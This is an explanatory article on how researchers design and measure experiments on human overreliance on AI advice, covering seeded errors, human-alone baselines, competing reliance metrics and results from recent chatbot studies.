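# Overreliance experiments with language-model assistants and decision aids

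## How an overreliance experiment works

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Researchers study it by giving people a task, showing them advice from an AI, making sure that some of it is wrong, and counting how often people follow the wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice is called underreliance, and accepting correct advice while rejecting wrong advice is called appropriate reliance. The AI in these experiments is often a decision aid, a system that recommends an answer but leaves the decision to a person. For example, a program might rate a loan applicant as risky, and a bank clerk then approves or refuses the loan. Newer experiments more often use a language-model assistant such as ChatGPT, which answers in free text and takes follow-up questions.

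The method comes from research on automation in cockpits and control rooms. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the 1990s, describes a programme of experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of watching and checking for oneself. The report separates omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it, from commission errors, in which people follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. A related term, complacency, means a decline in attention among people who supervise a machine that usually works. Around 2020, a growing number of researchers were running such experiments with classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed this work, in which people predicted reoffending, approved loans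 and diagnosed diseases with a model's help. Many later experiments used chatbots instead, and the latest ones concern agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by taking actions such as editing files or using a browser.

Two questions recur in this research. The first is when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Overreliance matters here because someone who accepts every answer can only match the AI. The second is whether findings about accepting an AI's judgments still hold when people delegate actions to an agent, whose mistakes may take effect before anyone has checked them.

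### One trial

In an invented experiment on everyday arithmetic, a participant who has signed up online for a small payment reads a question. A shop cuts the price of a coat by 20 percent, and a week later raises the new price by 20 percent. Is the coat now cheaper than at first, more expensive, or the same price? A box under the question shows the AI's answer: "The same price. The two changes are equal and cancel out." The experimenters know that this is wrong. A coat that cost 100 euros falls to 80, and 20 percent of 80 is only 16, so the coat ends up at 96. The participant picks one of the three options and goes on to the next question, where the AI's answer may well be right.

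Suppose the AI wrongly answers "the same price" when the correct answer is "cheaper". The participant can agree with the AI, give the correct answer, or answer "more expensive", a mistake unrelated to the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) sorted participants' answers this way in *To Trust or to Think* whenever the AI was wrong. Only agreement with the AI's wrong answer can count as overreliance, and researchers differ over how to count it.

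A seeded error is a wrong output that experimenters plant or select. A useful one is indisputably wrong but plausible enough that a reasonable person might believe it. Participants also need some way to detect the error, as in the coat example, where they can check the answer in a minute with a pencil. If they were instead asked for the melting point of an obscure alloy and had nowhere to look it up, accepting the AI's answer would be sensible, and the trial would reveal little about their judgment.

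Many experiments add a step in which the participant answers without help before seeing the AI's answer, and can then revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found this procedure in 20 of them. Four, including some that ran both versions, showed the AI's answer at once. If a participant says "cheaper", sees the AI's answer and switches to "the same price", the experimenters can tell that the advice caused the mistake. When the advice is there from the start, they can't distinguish a participant who was persuaded by it from one who would have made the same mistake anyway.

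But asking people to answer before they see the advice may also change how they weigh it, because they have already committed to an answer. Buçinca and colleagues included this procedure among their techniques for making people think harder. Few people outside the laboratory write down their own answer before they ask a chatbot, so results from answer-first experiments may not apply to everyday use.

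### Where the errors come from

The simplest approach is to give people a real AI and wait for it to make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) includes an example in its table of how experiments introduced AI errors. In this medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, members of the public worked through ten clinical scenarios with a language model and saw whatever errors it happened to make. This is close to real use, but it gives experimenters little control over how many errors occur, on which questions, and how easy they are to spot. A good model may make too few mistakes to study, and two participants may never see the same one.

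Most of the alternatives give up some realism for control. Experimenters can simulate the AI by preparing its outputs by hand instead of running a model. Researchers in human-computer interaction call this a Wizard of Oz study. According to Lai and colleagues, it lets researchers set the accuracy, choose the kind of error and try different styles of explanation without building anything. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI.

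In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had supposedly recognised and suggested substitutes. It was right about the main source of carbohydrates 75 percent of the time. To produce an error, the researchers left that ingredient off the list, so the AI suggested replacing the second-highest ingredient, which in these meals was always low in carbohydrates. The mistake looked like a failure of image recognition, and participants who compared the list with the picture might catch it. The researchers say they simulated the AI instead of training a real model so that they could control the type and prevalence of its errors.

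Chatbots are harder to simulate because people can ask them anything. If participants can't reply, experimenters can write the answers in advance and show them as fixed text, as in the coat example. They can also alter a real model's output. According to the table by Blanchard and colleagues, Liu and colleagues injected plausible misinformation into a language model's responses. A third method is to steer a working chatbot with hidden instructions. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, built ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, into a survey with seven reasoning puzzles, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. For each puzzle, instructions that the participant never saw made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short rationale. Without such instructions, a strong chatbot would get many of these puzzles right, so an experiment about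 its errors has to induce them. On any other subject, the chatbot responded as usual.

Participants in this experiment could ask a live chatbot for help or ignore it, and those who ignored it never saw the seeded error. Those who asked may differ from the rest in ability or in how much they trust AI, so analyzing only them could bias the results. Comparing everyone who had access to the chatbot with everyone who had none avoids this problem, but the group with access then includes people whom the advice could not have affected.

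Results from experiments with planted errors may not fully apply to real tools. Lai and colleagues warn that model behaviour is complex and that an unrealistic simulation can undermine a study's validity. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises a related point about an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Because the product did not exist, the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice that supposedly comes from an AI, not how they work with a tool they have used for a year. The researchers also chose the error rate, so this kind of experiment can show how people react to wrong answers but not how often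 wrong answers occur in practice.

The choice of participants also limits the conclusions. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 used novices, usually lay people or workers from online platforms, and many set tasks outside the participants' expertise. Experiments with radiologists are rare and expensive. Buçinca and colleagues chose a task about meals because lay people know something about food, whereas judges and doctors are hard to recruit.

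### What experimenters vary

Once the experimenters can control the AI's errors, they vary one factor and measure whether it changes how often participants accept the AI's answers. The most basic factor is accuracy. In the coat experiment, half the participants might see the wrong answer and half the right one. Or the AI might be right on nine questions in ten for one group and six in ten for another, to test whether people notice and adjust. The kind of error matters too, since an arithmetic mistake may be easier to catch than a false premise.

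Explanations are the reasons shown with an answer, whether or not they reflect how the model reached it. For example, one group could see the answer "The same price" with the explanation "The two changes are equal and cancel out", a second could see only the answer, and a third could see the calculation written out line by line, including the faulty step. In the meal experiment, the explanation consisted of two estimates for each substitute, the reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. Some participants also saw a statement of how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain.

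A verification aid is anything that helps a person check an output. For the coat, it could be an on-screen calculator. For a chatbot's factual claim, it might be a link to a source or the retrieved passage on which the answer rests, and for an agent, a log of its actions. Skitka's experiment is an early example. Participants watched a simulated flight display on which an automated monitor announced events and recommended responses. They learned beforehand that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges beside it were always accurate, so to check a directive they only had to look at the gauges.

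Researchers seed errors so that both groups see the same wrong answers. If the group given explanations saw different mistakes from the group given bare answers, a difference in acceptance might be due to the mistakes. When the mistakes are the same, only the explanations or chance can account for the difference.

### The people who had no AI

Suppose 100 participants see the wrong answer about the coat and 65 of them choose "the same price". Counting all 65 as overreliance would overstate it, because the answer is tempting even without the advice. If another 100 people get the same question with no AI and 40 of them choose "the same price", the wrong advice accounts for roughly 25 of the 65, and the other 40 would probably have made the mistake anyway. The accuracy of people without the AI on the same tasks is called the human-alone baseline. Without it, an experiment can't separate the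 harm done by bad advice from the difficulty of the question.

Skitka built one of the experiments in the NASA report around this comparison. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights with 100 events in all, such as a gauge entering its red zone. One group had the automated monitor and the other did not. On six events the monitor gave no prompt, so both groups faced the same situation, and any difference in how many they missed had to come from having had the monitor the rest of the time. On six other events the monitor gave a wrong directive. The groups could not be compared in the same way on these events, because a person without a monitor has no directive to follow. Question-and-answer experiments largely avoid this problem, because someone who never saw the AI can still answer "the same price". Buçinca and colleagues likewise compared people who saw a wrong suggestion with people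 who saw the same meal without a suggestion.

The AI-alone baseline is the AI's accuracy when it works without a person, and in a simulated study the experimenters set it themselves. Suppose 50 of the 100 people without AI get the coat right, compared with 30 of 100 after wrong advice and 80 of 100 after right advice. If every question produced these rates and the AI were right three times in four, people with the AI would average 67.5 percent. That is higher than the 50 percent they manage alone, a gain researchers call augmentation, but lower than the AI's own 75 percent. An experiment needs the baseline of people without AI to detect the gain, and the AI-alone baseline to detect the shortfall.

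### Assigning people and fixing the plan

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one version of the experiment, and the researchers compare groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees several versions, and the researchers compare each person's results across them. Within-subjects designs need fewer people because differences in ability between individuals don't affect the comparison, but one version can affect how participants respond to the next. For example, a participant who notices the AI make a serious mistake on the third question may distrust it for the rest of the session. Randomising the order spreads this effect over all the questions but does not remove it. Between-subjects designs avoid this problem, but they rely on random assignment to make the groups alike, which works better with larger groups.

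Many experiments combine between-subjects and within-subjects designs. In their first experiment, Shaw and Nave varied access to the chatbot between subjects (121 people worked alone and 238 could consult it) and varied the correctness of its answers within subjects, so people with access could receive both right and wrong advice. In the meal experiment, each person worked through two blocks of 13 questions under two different versions of the interface. One person's answers are not independent of each other, because a trusting participant will tend to be trusting throughout, so the statistical analysis has to account for this dependence.

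Preregistration means publicly posting the design and planned analysis before seeing any outcomes. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* also requires researchers to report every analysis they planned. Shaw and Nave preregistered their experiments. Preregistration matters in this field because experimenters have so many reasonable choices. The coat study could count every participant, or leave out those who answered in under three seconds. It could count all agreement with the wrong answer, or only agreement by people who had first said something else. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for choosing an ingredient that was not on the plate in more than 55 percent of the questions. Excluding people who click at random is sensible, but the threshold could as easily have been 40 or 70 percent. Setting it in advance prevents researchers from picking one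 to suit the results.

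## What counts as overreliance and how it is measured

Researchers disagree about which acceptances of wrong advice count as overreliance and what to divide their number by. The same answers can give an overreliance rate of 65 percent or 20 percent, depending on these choices.

### The competing measures

The simplest measure of overreliance is the percentage of wrong AI answers that participants give as their own final answers. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) use this definition in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, so a person who agrees with the AI on 80 percent of the questions it gets wrong has an overreliance of 80 percent. The measure works even when the advice is on the screen from the start, because participants don't have to answer before seeing it.

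Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that agreement can't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. Their alternative requires a first answer given without help. It leaves out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, and consists of two ratios:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches from a wrong first answer to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

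Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and 1 is best. Among yes-or-no questions that people first answered correctly and the AI got wrong, 1 − RSR is the share on which they switched to the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues call this switch over-reliance.

Some researchers report the switch fraction instead. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the number of times people switched to the AI's answer divided by the number of times they initially disagreed with it. This measures the AI's influence, but it combines good and bad switches unless researchers calculate it separately for wrong advice. Researchers can also measure the harm directly by subtracting the accuracy of people who saw wrong advice from the accuracy of people working without AI on the same questions.

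These measures give very different results on the coat question. Suppose 100 people answer it before they see the AI's wrong answer, "the same price". At first, 50 correctly say "cheaper", 40 say "the same price" and 10 say "more expensive". After seeing the AI's answer, 20 of the 50 who were right and 5 of the 10 who said "more expensive" switch to "the same price". Nobody else changes their answer.

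| Measure, for wrong advice only | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong advice | 65 of 100 people | 65% |
| Switch fraction | 25 of the 60 who first disagreed | 42% |
| Right first answers given up (1 − RSR) | 20 of the 50 who were first right | 40% |
| Agreement above the human-alone baseline | 65% − 40% | 25 points |
| Accuracy lost against the human-alone baseline | 50% − 30% | 20 points |

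Part of the spread comes from the five people who switched from one wrong answer to another. They count towards agreement and the switch fraction, but their accuracy did not fall and they had no right answer to give up.

Researchers also disagree about which outcomes count as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis list the eight possible combinations of a right or wrong first answer from the user, right or wrong advice from the AI, and a right or wrong final answer. The traditional definition considers only the advice and the final answer, so it counts the case where all three are wrong as over-reliance. Researchers who follow Schemmer and colleagues exclude that case. A third group, which studies how far technology dominates its users, calls a switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one "beneficial over-reliance". Of the 22 experiments in the review, ten used the traditional definition,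 ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, and two came from the third group.

Real experiments produce the same conflicts. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier. For half the participants, the words that had most influenced the classifier were also highlighted. RAIR was 39 percent with the highlighting and 30 percent without it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while RSR hardly differed (69 and 72 percent). The highlighting therefore seems to have helped people take up correct advice without clearly increasing overreliance. But neither group passed a stricter test the researchers also propose, under which reliance is appropriate only if people with the AI do better than both the people alone and the AI alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found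 that explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based on features, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

Combining both kinds of success into one score hides such conflicts. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people did not become measurably better at telling right advice from wrong. They overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without. The score rose because they accepted more advice from an AI that was usually right. For example, if an AI is right three times in four and people accept 4 percentage points more of its advice, whether right or wrong, they gain 3 points on right advice and lose 1 on wrong advice.

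In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) generally define over-reliance as accepting a larger share of recommendations than the AI gets right. This definition can reverse the conclusion drawn from measuring agreement with wrong advice. Suppose an AI answers seven of ten yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person accepts seven of its answers, including all three wrong ones. The person has agreed with 100 percent of the wrong advice and made only four correct decisions, but has not over-relied by this definition, because the share of answers accepted equals the share the AI got right.

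Overreliance rates also depend on the denominator. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports over-reliance of only 1.7 percent. That is a share of the times the humans were initially correct, so it can't be compared with a share of all wrong advice.

All these measures suit tasks with a fixed set of answers. For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved towards the advice divided by the distance between their first guess and the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, is told 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that reliance on chatbots is harder to score, because their answers can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. If a chatbot's paragraph contains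 four true claims and one false one, the experimenters have to decide beforehand what counts as accepting it.

### Agreement by chance

Some people would give the same wrong answer as the AI without seeing its advice, like the 40 who got the coat question wrong unaided. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who errs unaided would do so, because there is only one wrong answer. If 40 percent of unaided people err and 60 percent of those who see the wrong advice agree with it, the advice accounts for only 20 percentage points. Since 60 percent would have been right without the advice, the AI misled, on balance, one in three of them. The true number could be higher if the advice also pushed some people away from the wrong answer.

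Offering more options reduces accidental agreement. With four, a person who guesses at random matches a wrong AI 25 percent of the time instead of 50, which Vasconcelos and colleagues gave as a reason for using mazes with four possible exits. But people rarely guess at random. Suppose again that 40 percent of unaided people err, now with three wrong options. If their errors are spread evenly, about 13 percent match the AI by accident, so if 60 percent of people agree with the AI when they see its advice, 47 points of that are due to its influence. If all 40 percent are drawn to the same wrong option and the AI recommends it, the influence is back to 20 points.

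The baseline rate of agreement with wrong answers has to come from people answering the same questions without help, and it can differ greatly from one question to the next. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 90 students answered 30 two-option questions unaided. They were right 47 percent of the time on average, but the figure ranged from 19 percent on the hardest question to 88 percent on the easiest. Wrong advice would have matched the answers of 81 percent of them on the hardest question and 12 percent on the easiest. It could therefore raise agreement on the hardest question by at most 19 percentage points, so very difficult questions leave little room to detect an effect.

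### When accepting everything is the best policy

Suppose an AI answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person working alone answers 60 percent correctly. Nothing indicates which of the AI's answers are wrong, and the person is equally accurate on the questions the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong. If the person accepts every AI answer, they will be right 90 percent of the time, but their overreliance will be 100 percent by the simplest measure, which is the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts.

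Any attempt to lower measured overreliance here makes the decisions worse. If the person sets the AI's answer aside on one question in ten, chosen at random, and answers alone, accuracy falls to 87 percent while overreliance falls only to 94 percent. Ignoring the AI altogether would reduce overreliance to 40 percent, but accuracy would fall to 60 percent. Disagreement is also weak evidence that the AI is wrong, because when the person's own answer differs from the AI's, the AI is right six times out of seven.

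Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, conclude that relying on an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time is appropriate even when it turns out to be wrong. They call the usual definition of appropriate reliance outcome-graded, because it judges a decision by its outcome. Under that definition, if two identical loan applications receive the same recommendation but one borrower repays and the other defaults, following the AI was appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when a person follows whoever is more likely to be right given what is known at the time. Schemmer and colleagues accept the same point for purely random errors, where they say people should always follow the AI if it is better on average and never if it is worse.

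But this defence depends on what the user knew. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, and Schemmer and colleagues gave them only a general idea of how it worked. A participant who accepted everything in such an experiment may have formed a sound estimate of the AI's accuracy from experience, or may never have thought about it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) criticises measures based only on outcomes because they cannot separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance". One way to tell them apart is to make the AI worse, or plant an obvious error, and see whether the person still accepts everything. Errors also follow patterns more often than the example suggests. Fok and Weld mention photographers who know that automatic exposure fails in snow and override it there.

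The measure is still useful, because a hospital that employs someone to catch a machine's mistakes needs to know if every error got past that person. But it is misleading when read as a verdict on the person's judgment. It also doesn't measure how often errors occur. In the example of the 90 percent AI, an overreliance of 100 percent leads to a wrong decision one time in ten. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) accounts for frequency by multiplying the rate at which a model gives confidently worded wrong answers by the rate at which people rely on confident wording. The product was nearly 10 percent for GPT-4o and 40 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model.

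If people can't tell an AI's errors from its correct answers, reviewing its advice can't improve on its accuracy, and asking them to think harder may make their decisions worse. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (posted online in 2013, but written earlier) gives the example of a user who is right 60 percent of the time alone. The user considers advice from a more accurate aid and accepts it half the time. Otherwise, the user has to solve the problem in the time that remains, and is right only 40 percent of the time. Overall accuracy is 55 percent, lower than without the aid. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model that separates how readily people accept advice from how well they distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. When the AI is more accurate, accepting its advice freely can work better than bringing in a second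 person to settle disagreements, even if the user is poor at spotting errors.

Experimenters can make accepting all of an AI's advice a poor policy by choosing which cases participants see. The classifier in the hotel-review experiment was 86 percent accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that it was right on only half of those that participants saw. Accepting all its advice would have been a fairly good policy at its usual accuracy, but was no better than chance in the experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to avoid favoring either people or the AI by setting the AI's accuracy at 80 percent, close to the 83.5 percent that people had reached alone in pilot studies.

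Blame depends on whether a better policy was available. With the coat, anyone could have found the error with pencil and paper, so accepting the answer can fairly be called the user's mistake. With the 90 percent AI, no better policy existed, so the fault lies with whoever expected the person to act as a safeguard. To apply this distinction to real data, researchers need to estimate the best a participant could have done.

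### Separating how much people rely from how well they choose

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, supply such an estimate. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. Cases of agreement drop out, because they can't show whom the person followed. The framework then compares four scores, all in the same units, such as the percentage of correct decisions:

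- The rational baseline, R₀, is the better of two fixed policies: always following the AI, or always following one's own answer.
- The rational benchmark, R, is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two answers case by case and makes the best use of the available information.
- The mis-reliant rational benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best score this ideal decision-maker could reach if forced to accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the participant did.
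- The behavioural performance, B, is the participant's actual score.

The difference Δ = R − R₀ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. The participant's shortfall from the benchmark then splits into two parts:

Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ

Reliance loss comes from accepting too much or too little overall. Discrimination loss comes from accepting the AI's answers in the wrong places.

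In an invented example, a person and an AI each label 100 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. They agree on 60 and are both right on 54 of those. They disagree on 20 long reviews, where the AI is right 15 times, and on 20 short ones, where it is right 5 times. Each alone would score 74, so R₀ is 74. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on long reviews and the person on short ones, gets 30 of the 40 disagreements right, and scores 84. Δ is therefore 10, and the ideal reliance level is 50 percent.

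Suppose a participant accepts the AI's answer in 24 of the 40 disagreements, on 16 long reviews and 8 short ones. On average, the participant gets 24 of the 40 right and scores 78. With the same number of acceptances, the ideal decision-maker would accept the AI's answer on all 20 long reviews and only 4 short ones, and score 82. Reliance loss is (84 − 82) ÷ 10 = 0.2, and discrimination loss is (82 − 78) ÷ 10 = 0.4. The table compares this participant with one who always accepts the AI's answer and one who accepts it in half the disagreements, chosen at random.

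| Participant | Reliance level | Agreement with wrong advice | Score (B) | Best score at that level (Rᵐ) | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 16 long, 8 short | 60% | 62% | 78 | 82 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 74 | 74 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Accepts half at random | 50% | 62% | 74 | 84 | 0 | 1.0 |

The participant who accepts everything and the one who accepts at random have the same score but need different help. The one who accepts everything should accept less, while the random one already accepts the right amount and needs to learn that the AI is bad at short reviews. Measuring how often people agree with wrong advice would not reveal the random participant's problem. That rate is 62 percent both for the random participant and for the one who scores four points higher, because it leaves out the correct advice that people reject.

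With the 90 percent AI, the baseline and the benchmark are both 90, so Δ is zero and the two fractions, which divide by Δ, are undefined. But the participant who accepts everything has reached the best possible score and does not over-rely.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people accepted the AI's answers more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept, so warning people to trust the AI less would have recovered only a small part of it.

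The benchmark is hard to estimate when every question is a different text. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues in effect let the ideal decision-maker know who was right on each question, which can overstate discrimination loss because nobody could have detected some of those errors. They report that their conclusions held under a more cautious method that groups similar questions. The framework also assumes that people choose between two given answers, so it does not cover participants who average two estimates or arrive at a third answer. It also can't show whether poor choices come from misjudging the AI or from misjudging oneself.

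### Why trust ratings are no substitute

Reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude, so asking people how much they trust an AI would be much easier than measuring reliance but is not a substitute for it. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people may rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they doubted AI's competence, citing hallucinations and weak mathematics, yet they relied on it heavily.

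Self-reported trust and reliance are only loosely related to behaviour in experiments that record both. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance correlated with following the AI's advice at r = 0.425, so it accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was almost identical in the two groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), but the group with highlighted words followed correct advice more often.

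A trust rating would not measure overreliance even if it correlated perfectly with acceptance. It is usually a single number for the whole system, given at the end of the session. Two people could both answer 5 out of 7 and accept the same number of recommendations, even if one accepted mostly correct recommendations and the other mostly incorrect ones.

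## How often people accept wrong answers from language models

In the first of three preregistered experiments by Shaw and Nave, people who asked a chatbot for help with a reasoning puzzle accepted about four in five of its wrong answers. This figure excludes everyone who never asked, and some of the people who accepted a wrong answer would have made the same mistake without the chatbot.

### A chatbot that is right half the time

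The three experiments and a small online replication included 1,372 people, and all used the seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers described earlier. In the first experiment, 359 people worked on the puzzles in a university laboratory, about a third of them alone. The others could consult a chatbot whose hidden instructions made it right or wrong at random, and they consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

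People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened it. Shaw and Nave interpret this difference as the characteristic sign of "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool such as a calculator but keep thinking.

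"Surrender" seems too strong a word, given the averages. The chatbot was as likely to be right as wrong, so people with access to it solved about 51 percent of the puzzles overall, the average of 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8 percent. Because they were wrong more than half the time, even copying a source that is right half the time would have raised their score by about four points. The swing therefore shows that people's results depended heavily on the chatbot, but it doesn't show that depending on it lowered their scores overall. They could still have done much better, since anyone who works through such a puzzle carefully can keep the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

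People did not always copy the chatbot's answer. On puzzles where its answer was wrong, they left it closed 47 percent of the time, and when they opened it, they rejected its answer a fifth of the time. If those who left it closed did as well as people who had no chatbot, whose accuracy was 45.8 percent, they would account for about 22 points of accuracy (47 percent of 45.8). Those who opened it and rejected its answer would add at most 11 points (a fifth of 53 percent). The total is close to the observed 31.5 percent. If everyone who opened the chatbot had copied its answer, accuracy would have been about 22 percent.

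Wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 points across all puzzles. If, as before, the whole loss came from the puzzles on which people asked the chatbot, accuracy on those fell by about 27 points. This gives a better idea of the damage than the 79.8 percent does, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, and many of the people who followed it would probably have made the same mistake unaided.

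The confidence ratings fit the idea of surrender better. People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at an average of 77.0 out of 100, 11.7 points above people working alone, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers across their seven puzzles rose. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle, and it was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

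Shaw and Nave also pooled all their data and looked only at cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They classed 73.2 percent of these as surrender, because the person gave the chatbot's answer, and 19.7 percent as offloading, because the person rejected it and got the puzzle right. In the remaining 7.1 percent, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one. This classification relies on answers alone, so it counts a participant who read the chatbot's rationale closely and found it convincing as having surrendered, the same as one who copied the answer without reading. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

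### Time limits, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, chosen at random. Nearly half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They opened the chatbot slightly less often than people without a time limit (on 49.9 percent of puzzles, against 53.9 percent) and followed its wrong answers at almost the same rate (72.3 percent, against 74.6 percent). The time limit mainly reduced accuracy, partly because puzzles left unanswered when time ran out counted as wrong.

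When the chatbot was right, it could more than offset the effect of the time limit. Among people who used it at least twice, those with 30 seconds solved 71.3 percent of the puzzles it got right, while people with unlimited time and no chatbot solved 46.9 percent. The same users with 30 seconds solved 12.1 percent of the puzzles it got wrong.

The third experiment tested whether people would be more careful if they were paid for accuracy. Of 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket in a 20-dollar lottery for each right answer, and were told after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent for the other participants. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2 against 87.6 percent), so they were more selective, not just more suspicious. Still, they accepted more than half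 of the wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because the same people received both.

| Experiment and condition | Accuracy without the chatbot | Accuracy with access to it |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
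| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

People were more accurate on average with the half-wrong chatbot than without it in every condition except the last, which included payment and feedback. In that condition, people solved 64.2 percent of the puzzles unaided, so always copying the chatbot would have lowered their accuracy by 14 points. They avoided nearly all of that loss by following its answers selectively, but the chatbot did not improve their accuracy. The unaided figures for the second and third experiments come from only one puzzle per person, so the one-point gap in the last row means little.

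### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

The main outcome in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) was how often people declined to answer when they didn't know, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. The paper reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Four were preregistered and the other was a replication. Everyone was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave any of them blank or write "I don't know".

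The researchers asked about details that people rarely describe in writing, so that a language model trained on text would tend to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got these questions wrong. Participants could query it live in the first experiment, and in the later ones they saw answers it had already given. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, like the summary at the top of a page of search results. Some participants in the last three experiments earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

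| Study | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

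"I don't know" answers fell sharply in every row. The fall was about as large when people had to request the advice as when it appeared automatically. Confidence rose. In the second study, without payment, people's average confidence rating was 29.6 out of 100 when they had no AI and 75.9 when they could consult one that was nearly always wrong.

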